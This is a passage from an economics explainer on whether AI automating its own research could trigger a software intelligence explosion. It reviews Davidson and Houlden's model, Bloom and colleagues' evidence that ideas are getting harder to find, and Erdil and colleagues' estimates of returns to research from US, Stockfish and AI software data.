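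- **The distance to the limits of software** is how much more efficient training could become. They guess that human learning is 100 to a million times as efficient as the training of these first AI researchers would be, and that the best possible software is a further four to ten factors of ten beyond human learning. Together that makes 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

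A fourth parameter, which corresponds to λ but is reduced because the supply of computing power is fixed, affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden draw all four parameters at random from their ranges many times and run the model for each draw. They find a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years do. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months are 41% and 12%. A "year of AI progress" includes the past contribution of growing computing power, which they put at half, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

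They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. They describe the distance to the limits as "a massive remaining uncertainty" but don't rank the parameters. Their equations allow a rough ranking. The last column below gives the progress in the first year when one parameter moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their medians. It assumes, as they do, that software had recently been doubling every three months, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings.

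| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 |

Over its full range, r matters most, followed by the initial speed-up. The distance to the limits matters less for a typical first year, but it caps the most extreme outcomes. For example, if the limits are only six years of progress away, ten years of progress can't fit into one year, however high r is.

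### Why the ceiling blurs the threshold

Any ceiling on A rules out a singularity, which removes the sharpest difference between the two sides of r = 1. The remaining difference depends on how the ceiling takes effect. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 then drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. At that point progress is only about 30% faster than at the start, and it slows down afterward.

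Progress slows from the beginning if r starts at 0.9, but starting at 1.1, on the other side of the threshold, makes less difference than one might expect. With the other parameters at their medians, the first year brings about 2.5 years of progress if r starts at 0.9 and about 3.6 if it starts at 1.1. If r stayed constant, the figures would be about 3.0 and 6.1, and growth with r at 1.1 would reach a singularity after 20 months.

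Much depends on whether returns decline steadily or hold up until software is close to its limits. Davidson and Houlden consider both possible, and say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. According to Ord, if returns held up, growth would follow the formula closely at first and flatten only near the ceiling, as a population does when it runs out of room. If the ceiling were many factors of ten above the starting point, the formula might be accurate only briefly yet cover an enormous range of capabilities. In that case the difference between an r just above 1 and one just below it would build up for years before the ceiling erased it.

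### A fast start with r below 1

The initial speed-up multiplies the pace of progress whatever r is. With r = 0.9 and a speed-up of 32, the first year in Davidson and Houlden's model brings about 4.2 years of progress. With r = 1.2 and a speed-up of 2, it brings about 1.1 years. Progress accelerates only in the second case, but a government with a year to respond would have far more to deal with in the first. So a finding that r is below 1 would not rule out several years of progress in a single year.

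The jump would be less abrupt if AI took over research gradually. Davidson and Houlden test this with a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. Because this version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 to 14. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten years rises to 32%. The higher returns and more distant limits therefore mainly make extreme outcomes more likely.

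Automation may be advancing faster than a five-year build-up would suggest. GovAI cites a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. However, the share of work that AI completes doesn't measure how much faster research gets done.

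## The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

In 2014, chip companies needed about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. This is the leading example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They report that research effort rises steeply while growth stays flat or slows in every case they examine. The β of 3.1 for the US economy, which corresponds to an r of 0.32, also comes from their work. Yet the same method gives an r of about 5 for chips, far above 1.

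### Measuring research effort

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and call the result research productivity. In the idea production function with λ = 1, this ratio equals θ × A^(−β), so a falling ratio means β is above 0.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures research input by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree, rather than by counting researchers. If such a graduate earns $100,000, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million has 100 effective researchers, however it splits the money between people and equipment. Wages rise with technology, so if spending were divided by consumer prices instead, research input would appear to grow even with a fixed number of researchers. Research productivity would then appear to fall even if ideas were not getting harder to find (β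 = 0). Dividing by wages also gives less weight to researchers who earn less, presumably because they are less able.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure progress by TFP growth in each decade. They measure spending by national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also covers software, books, music and films. In the working-paper version (2017), they find that effective research rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the growth of research, while slower TFP growth contributes a factor of less than 2. With research productivity falling at this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

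### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Jones's critics propose that researchers have merely spread out over more products. National totals can't rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues test it by looking at individual products.

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and assumes that transistor counts grow at a steady 35% a year. For crops, it compares yields per acre with public and private research spending. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Effective research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and its productivity fell by a factor of 52. If research on protecting crops from weeds and pests is included, research rose only about fivefold and its productivity fell by a factor of 12.

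Medicine fits the method less well, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure progress in years of life saved, and effort by the number of scientific publications. In the mid-1980s, each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But it had been rising before the mid-1980s, so progress can get easier for a while before it gets harder. Counting publications would also make researchers look less productive if they split the same work into more papers. The analysis of new drugs avoids this problem by measuring effort by what drug companies spend. Their effective research rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while approvals per unit of research fell by a factor of five.

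These cases might be unusual, so the last test uses publicly traded US firms. It measures new ideas by growth in sales, employment, market value or sales per worker. Across these measures, research productivity falls by about 9% a year on average, so a firm needs about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to grow at the same rate. The main sample includes only decades in which a firm grew. When Bloom and colleagues include the other firms and count any growth below 1% as 1%, productivity measured by sales still falls by a factor of 7.9 over three decades, compared with 9.2 in the main sample. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same pattern.

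### What the figures imply for r

With λ = 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of technology, so β is the rate of decline divided by the growth rate, and r is 1/β. For chips, research productivity falls 7% a year and technology grows 35% a year, so β is 0.2 and r is 5.

The table shows the working paper's estimates. The published article lowers the figure for the US economy from 3.4 to 3.1. Medicine is missing because its progress is measured in years of life saved, which aren't a percentage growth rate and so don't yield a β.

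| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 (published: 3.1) | 0.29 (published: 0.32) |
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
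| Cotton, seed research only | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | rise of 1.3% | −0.9 | none, as gains got easier |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Firms, by sales, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by employment | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

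Chips have by far the highest r in the table. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell quickly because research grew so quickly, not because returns were low. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

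The values for firms are close to 1, but they are weak evidence about technology. A β of 1.1 for sales implies that these firms' sales grew by about 10% a year, much faster than the economy. The sample consists of firms that survived and grew, and a firm can increase its sales through advertising or acquisitions without discovering anything.

The assumption that λ = 1 matters less than one might expect. In steady growth, r is simply g_A/g_R, whatever the value of λ. The choice does matter if growth has been slowing. If the growth rate itself shrinks by a proportion s each year, the idea production function gives

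r = g_A / (g_R + s/λ).

For the US economy, g_A is about 1.5%, g_R is 4.3% and s is about 0.8%. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces r only from about 0.29 to 0.25.

All of these are point estimates, and Erdil and colleagues have since re-analysed the US data to find out how much uncertainty surrounds them.

### Borrowing a value for AI

Leaving aside cotton's negative β, r ranges from 0.14 for corn seed to 5 for chips, a factor of about 35. A forecaster who models AI software on computer chips would expect a software intelligence explosion, while one who models it on crops or the whole economy would expect progress to fade. Without evidence about AI software itself, the forecast depends on the choice of analogy.

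One reason not to apply the r for chips to software is that r depends on the unit of measurement. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area, so an r of 5 for transistors per unit of area is equivalent to an r of 2.5 for the reduction in width. Almeida and colleagues use a β of 0.4 for the overall productivity of the semiconductor industry, which also gives an r of 2.5. None of these units measures how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, the quantity that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

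Chip researchers also had help from outside their industry, such as the discoveries in materials science that Bloom and colleagues mention. Such help would raise the measured productivity of chip research without adding to the measured effort, so, as they point out, it can't explain why productivity fell. But it can raise the estimate of r above what it would be if the industry had relied on its own research. A software feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips would have less outside help, so an r estimated from chips could be too high for it.

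The low values of r for crops are no more reliable as a guide to AI software. Crop yields also depend on weather, soil and what farmers apply, and plants face biological limits that software doesn't. The variation in r across research fields is a reason to estimate it directly from data on AI software, even if those data are poor.

### Which researchers to count

r compares the growth of technology with the growth of research, so overstating the rise in research makes r too low. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the rise was overstated for chips. By the 2010s, only about a tenth of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, so much of its research was unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues had already tried adjusting for this, which cuts the rise in research effort from 18-fold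 to 8-fold.

Guzey and colleagues then add three assumptions of their own. If half of the remaining semiconductor research served other purposes, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise falls to fourfold. If talented people also left for software, and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas as before, the rise disappears. If ageing firms also make their researchers half as productive, chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

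They present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it very unlikely that the required effort really stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The exercise still shows the direction in which the estimates could be wrong. An 8-fold rise in effort would put r for chips at about 7, and a fourfold rise would put it at about 11. The working paper also includes a measure based on Intel alone, whose effort rose 347-fold, which lowers r to about 2.6. All three values are well above 1.

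Nintil instead counted only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply manufacturing equipment. Their effective research rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil considers this close to the paper's eightfold figure, but that figure covers 43 years, so effort grew much faster in Nintil's version. Transistor counts rose about 400-fold between 1995 and 2015, which gives an r of about 2.9.

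For the US economy, the main omission is foreign research, since American firms also use ideas from abroad. Including it would lower r if foreign research grew faster than US research, and raise r if it grew more slowly.

### Whether researchers have become less able

As research expands, it may draw in people with less talent for it. Bloom and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing research spending by wages, but they use the average wage of male graduates. They acknowledge that the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, a budget equal to 100 graduate salaries buys less research talent than it once did, and their method overstates the growth of research input. They repeated the calculations with output per person in place of graduate wages and got similar results.

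Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings, using a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. But most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education, as the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%.

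This decline would stop once the share of people in research levelled off, whereas a positive β makes progress harder for as long as technology advances. Ekerdt and Wu find that separating the two effects makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In the formula g_A = r × g_R, this multiplies r by 1.85, which would raise an r of 0.32 to about 0.59.

The size of the correction to r depends on how fast uncorrected research input grew. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If ability had fallen at that rate throughout Bloom and colleagues' longer series, research productivity would have declined by about 3.9% a year instead of 5.1%, and r would rise only to about 0.42.

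In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence from patents. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu note that lower ability may not be the only reason, because newer inventors may have more to learn before they can contribute. That burden would grow with the stock of knowledge, so it belongs in β and is not a reason to raise r.

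The correction matters for AI because a company can run more copies of an AI system without the added copies being less able. Past returns to research therefore understate what a growing AI workforce could achieve, to the extent that those returns were low because new recruits were weaker.

### Whether the growth figures capture new ideas

Guzey and colleagues also object to the definition of an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014, rather than 18 times less productive. Bloom and colleagues answer that ideas have no natural unit and that their subject is exponential growth. They had conceded in their paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The objection doesn't change r, because r is a comparison of doublings of technology with doublings of effort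 and doesn't depend on how ideas are counted.

Using total factor productivity (TFP) to measure innovation is a more serious problem. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Guzey and colleagues conclude that TFP should never be used to measure innovation, partly because it misses most of the value of free services such as web search.

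If technology has advanced faster than TFP, the true r is above 0.32. But for r to reach 1, technology would have had to rise 23-fold since the 1930s, as research effort did, and growth of 1.5% a year produces only about a threefold rise. Unmeasured benefits may also be irrelevant to the economy-wide feedback loop. A free encyclopedia makes its readers better off, but they can't invest that benefit in more machines. The loop depends on output that can be invested in machines, and TFP measures that better than it measures innovation in general.

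Guzey and colleagues add that US TFP has grown linearly since 1950, not exponentially. As Bloom and colleagues note in their reply, this undermines Guzey and colleagues' argument. Linear growth means a falling percentage growth rate, so percentage growth declined while research effort rose, which implies a lower r.

### Ideas that lead to less growth

Ideas might be as easy to find as ever but add less to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tests this by linking US patents to Census Bureau records on private firms from 1977 to 2021, then studying separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

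Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose over the period. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016, though Fort and colleagues caution that these estimates aren't causal. They find a statistically significant decline in patenting across all firms, regardless of spending, in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell.

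Patents per dollar measure the absolute number of new ideas per unit of research. In the idea production function with λ = 1, that number is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises with A whenever β is below 1, not only when β is zero. If A meant the stock of patents, the evidence would therefore suggest an r above 1, but the same r need not apply to productivity. For example, if each doubling of the patent stock raised TFP by only about 20%, an r of 1.2 for patents would correspond to an r of 0.32 for TFP. Patents also vary in value. Fort and colleagues address this with citations and a measure of breakthrough patents, both of which also rose relative to spending.

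The study's implications for r depend on why the rest of growth declined. If regulation or weaker competition held growth back, the fall in research productivity overstates β, and r for technology itself is higher than 0.32. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, which would be a form of diminishing returns to research and would leave r low.

Research spending in the data roughly tripled while growth stayed flat. If β were 0 and λ were 1, growth should have tripled too, so the first explanation would require other forces to have cancelled the whole increase. If λ were 0.5 instead, they would have had to cancel a rise of only about 70%, which is easier to believe.

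*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) also finds that the effect of a firm's research on its own productivity rose sharply in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, but that research became obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. A firm can therefore gain more from its research while the economy gains less, because part of the firm's gain comes from making its rivals' research obsolete. Higher returns for individual firms don't by themselves imply a higher r for the economy.

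A shortage of equipment may also help explain the apparent fall in research productivity. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate how US researchers and research equipment combined to produce patent applications between 1968 and 2019. They find an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that more researchers can't easily make up for a shortage of equipment. They conclude that equipment, not ideas, has become scarce. When applied to AI, the historical r would then overstate what extra researchers could achieve without more equipment, because past research budgets also paid for laboratories.

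*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, concludes from the dispute that the economy needs a large supply of AI researchers if low gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth. If the main constraint is something else, more researchers may produce many more ideas without much more growth.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in aggregate data. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* points out that infinitely many combinations of parameters fit the same record of rising research and steady growth. Suppose productivity is proportional to A^σ, where σ describes how fully the economy turns ideas into output. In steady growth, the record then determines only σ × λ/β. With λ = 1, a value of 0.32 could mean that σ is 1 and β is 3.1, or that σ is 0.5 and β is about 1.6. In the second case, if the economy came to make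 full use of its ideas, returns to research would double to about 0.64 without ideas becoming any easier to find.

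## How precisely historical data can pin down the exponent

Erdil and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the idea production function and applied them to the US economy and five kinds of software. For the whole US economy, they estimated an r of about 0.25 from 67 years of data, but the data barely constrain β and λ separately. For software, the best data come from the chess program Stockfish, and the resulting estimate of 0.825 is too imprecise to rule out values above 1.

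### Four methods of estimation

The idea production function has three unknown parameters, θ, β and λ. Even if luck played no part in research, estimating them would require the value of A on at least four dates and a record of research input between those dates. Real progress is noisy, so in practice the estimates require data from many more dates.

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input, as the previous section did for chips and crops. It needs only two averages, but it can mislead if growth is far from its steady pace.

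The second method is regression, which finds the values of β and λ that best fit the data. This works because the idea production function is linear in logarithms. Regression requires frequent measurements, and A must rise from each measurement to the next, because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. US TFP falls in some years, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use regression for the US economy.

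The third method, maximum likelihood, adds a random term for luck to the equation. It picks the values of β, λ, θ and the amount of luck that make the recorded history most probable. It can account for bad years and sudden jumps, but it needs plenty of data and a realistic description of luck. Erdil and colleagues found that the estimates of β, λ and r depend substantially on whether research projects running at the same time are assumed to share the same luck or to each have their own.

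Bayesian updating uses the same probabilities but starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values seem plausible before looking at the data. It then gives more weight to values that make the data more probable, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. The method works even with fewer data points than unknowns, but the less data there is, the more the posterior depends on the prior.

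### Why smooth trends carry so little information

If research input grows at exactly 5% a year and technology at exactly 1.5%, the formula for steady growth gives λ/β = 0.3. Any pair of values with that ratio fits the data perfectly, including λ = 0.3 with β = 1 and λ = 3 with β = 10. Another century of the same growth wouldn't help us choose between them.

Estimating λ and β separately depends on periods when research and technology depart from their usual trends. For example, if research input doubled overnight, the growth rate of technology would immediately rise by 23% with λ = 0.3, but eightfold with λ = 3. How quickly that gain faded would then reveal β.

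Economies rarely provide such periods. In the US data from Bloom and colleagues, the correlation between the logarithms of TFP and research input is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they move in perfect step. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the useful number of observations for separating β from λ to

n × (1 − ρ²).

With n = 67 and ρ = 0.974, that is about 3. A correlation of 0.9 would have left about 13.

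### The US economy

Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to the US data for 1948 to 2014. The table shows their estimates with standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance alone.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r | 0.245 | no finite value |
| r, if λ is assumed to be positive | 0.251 | 0.056 |

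The 95% confidence interval for β, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 0.5 to 10.3. β affects how long a temporary change in growth lasts. If technology normally grows 1.5% a year, half of a small deviation from that rate disappears after about 92 years if β is 0.5, but after less than five years if β is 10.3.

The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 resampled datasets. In six of those runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Because r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers and its denominator can come close to zero, r can take extreme values and has no finite standard error. Ruling out negative values of λ solves this problem and gives a 95% interval for r of roughly 0.14 to 0.36, far below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for an economy-wide explosion is r + b > 1, where b is the returns to expanding all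 other inputs. For r in this interval, b would have to exceed a value between 0.64 and 0.86.

The assumption that λ is positive matters more than it seems to, because the data don't clearly support it. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether measured research input affects productivity at all, they got a p-value of 0.13. If research had no effect, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 13% of the time, and economists usually require less than 5%. With λ = 0, productivity growth would slow as technology advanced, however many researchers there were. US growth did slow while research rose steadily, so it is hard to tell from the data whether this account is right or research drives growth.

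Research may still matter despite this result, but the case for its importance has to rest on other evidence, such as Fort and colleagues' finding, from firm records, that companies that spent more on research obtained more patents. Erdil and colleagues also think their result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' objection that Bloom and colleagues measured the wrong research input, since a close statistical fit would have been some evidence for the measure.

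### Other tests on national data

Any two series that rise over time will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Economists therefore test for cointegration, which means that two series may drift apart but keep returning to a fixed long-run relationship. *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) found such a relationship between the number of US researchers and TFP from 1981 to 2014. The estimates imply an r of about 0.37 for the US and about 0.17 for 19 other rich and middle-income countries.

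Herzer's separate estimates of β and λ, 0.34 and 0.13, are much lower than the 5.42 and 1.33 of Erdil and colleagues, but the equations differ. In Herzer's equation, past technology and current research determine this year's level of technology, while in the idea production function they determine how much technology improves during the year. A coefficient of 0.34 in Herzer's equation means that technology closes 34% of the gap to its long-run level each year. In the idea production function, that share is β times the growth rate, so with growth of 1% a year, the same speed would require a β of about 34. The estimate of λ would rise by the same factor, so r would still be 0.37.

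Even the ratio can depend on whether the model includes a time trend, which allows research to become steadily more or less productive for outside reasons, such as ideas from abroad. Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *R&D-Based Economic Growth, Directed Technical Change, and Environmental Policy*, used US data from 1960 to 2014 to relate productivity to employment and the share of output spent on research. With the trend, the estimates imply an r of about 1.3, with a 95% interval that starts at about 0.4 and has no upper limit. Without it, r is about 0.29, with an interval of about 0.19 to 0.61. One statistical test suggests keeping the trend, while another, which is more reliable in small samples, allows dropping it. Kruse-Andersen preferred the version without the trend.

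The result also depends on the year the data start, because the share of output that the US spent on research jumped in the mid-1950s. In data from 1953, the share appears to return to a stable level, as it should if β is 0 and a growing variety of products absorbs the extra researchers, but data from 1960 show no clear sign of this. Kruse-Andersen treated the jump as a one-off change after the Second World War and left out the earlier years. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023), a later version with data up to 2018, again found that innovation gets harder as technology advances.

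Other economists have reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. Of 17 studies that Herzer reviewed, nine favoured the theory of growing product variety and only one clearly favoured semi-endogenous growth. Herzer argues that all 17 have serious weaknesses, such as interpolating missing research data or using patents to measure knowledge. National data therefore fit a low r, but they don't yet show which equation describes research.

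### The chess program Stockfish

Stockfish offers a much better record. It is open source, and its developers measure how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these improvements into efficiency gains using the relationship between Stockfish's strength and its computing power. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because the older version would need twice the computation to match the newer one. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform where developers try out proposed changes.

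This gave 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Testing and efficiency moved together much less closely than research and TFP do in the US data, so maximum likelihood could estimate the two exponents separately. The estimates are 0.476 for β (standard error 0.066) and 0.392 for λ (0.079). Their ratio, r = λ/β, is 0.825 (0.15).

The link between testing and progress is also clearer, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The model gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a version with λ = 0 did, which they call only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the earlier part would include 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions and its efficiency jumped. If that jump had fallen in the later part, the comparison would have depended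 mainly on which version allowed for large jumps.

Dividing efficiency's average growth rate of 55% a year by testing's 23% gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.825. This method assumes that efficiency is growing at a steady rate. With r at 0.825 and testing growing 23% a year, that rate would be only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster, but the fitted exponents imply that its growth rate was falling by roughly 17% a year. Because the fast growth was temporary, dividing the averages overestimates r.

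Using 2.4 instead of 0.825 would completely change the forecast for AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the work by Erdil and colleagues, gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the estimates for other software because Stockfish has the best data. It concludes that, if AI research resembles work on chess engines, the estimate is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

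The evidence that the true value is below 1 is weak, because the estimate of 0.825 is only 1.2 standard errors below 1. The 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, which is wide enough to change even short forecasts. In the software model with β = 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, software after 26 months would be about 10 times as efficient at the bottom of this interval and about 230 times at the top.

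### How much data it would take

To distinguish an r of 0.9 from 1 at the usual 95% level, the gap of 0.1 must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error must be about 0.05 or less. That is a third of the standard error of the Stockfish estimate. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take about nine times as much comparable data, or roughly a century of Stockfish development.

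Even then, if the true r is 0.9, the estimate will be above 0.9 about half the time by chance, and the interval will include 1. For an 80% chance of excluding 1, the gap between 0.9 and 1 must be 2.8 standard errors, which requires roughly twice as much data.

| True r | Standard error needed for the 95% standard | Data needed, as a multiple of the Stockfish record | Multiple needed for an 80% chance of success |
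|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 860 | 1,800 |

Measuring the same 11 years more often would help very little. Daily figures show short-term ups and downs in more detail, but the average pace of progress still depends on how far efficiency rose between the first day and the last. A longer record would help, as would large changes in research effort. If those changes were unusually large, estimating the exponent could take less data than the table suggests.

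Combining nine projects like Stockfish would give a more precise estimate of r only if they had the same r, or if one knew how r varied between them. But the finest distinctions in the table matter least for forecasts of the next year or two, because values of r just above and just below 1 produce nearly the same growth at first.

### Estimates from a single data point

Most software fields have no record like Stockfish's. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they treated as one data point for a Bayesian update. The four fields are computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints). They measured research input by counting the people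 who published papers in each field.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r from dividing growth rates | Median r after updating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

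All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that field has perhaps the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The prior for r was deliberately vague. Its median was 1, so it favoured neither side of the threshold, and its 90% interval ran from 0.027 to 37.5. Surprisingly, a single data point narrowed this range to a factor of about three for computer vision.

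Much of the narrowing comes from a further assumption in the prior. Erdil and colleagues had to specify a typical rate of technological progress, and they chose one close to the steady pace implied by the growth of research input. Under that assumption, one observed growth rate is highly informative about r. If progress is much slower than the steady pace, for example, the estimate of r falls to account for part of the shortfall. They acknowledge that this choice has a significant effect. The choice also helps explain why the medians are close to the results of simple division, while β and λ individually remain very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05.

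For Stockfish, division overstated r by a factor of 2.9. An error of the same size in computer vision would put the true r at about 0.5, below the 90% interval. A single data point can't reveal such an error because it doesn't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Davidson and Houlden start their estimate for AI software from 1.4, and that figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that growth was near its steady pace.

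### Errors that more data can't fix

Standard errors and posterior intervals don't account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong things. If that happens, a longer record makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The first difficulty is deciding whose research to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people working on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group often grows much faster in a new field, because it starts from almost nobody, and faster growth in research input means a lower r. In computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who had written papers that also involved deep learning, the use of large neural networks. An r of 1.45 implies that this group grew by almost 90% a year. If the group had grown by only 30% a year, dividing the growth rates would have given an r of about 3.5.

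Other inputs may be missing altogether. Chan and colleagues point out that the computing power used in AI grew rapidly over the same years as software improved, so some of the apparent gains from research may come from computing power. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, also bring much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. Both effects would make past data overstate r for a world in which the stock of chips is fixed. The Stockfish data have a related problem, because they measure research input by the number of tests, which need computers as well as ideas.

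Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect, so in those cases the data can't show which measure is right. The choice of measure can still change the conclusion. When Herzer replaced the number of researchers with research spending, adjusted for general inflation, neither semi-endogenous growth nor the rival theory fitted the data.

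Technology is just as hard to measure. TFP growth is whatever growth remains after economists account for labour and capital, so it depends on how they measure everything else. For China, one estimate puts TFP growth at 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another dataset implies roughly zero. Dividing each figure by the same growth in research would give a substantial r from the first and an r near zero from the second.

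Software efficiency has no single value either, because a new method can save a lot of computation on one problem and little on another. Epoch AI notes that the computer vision figures measure how efficiently developers can train a model, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither directly measures how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so an r of 1 has no special significance for either set of figures. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true r could be higher.

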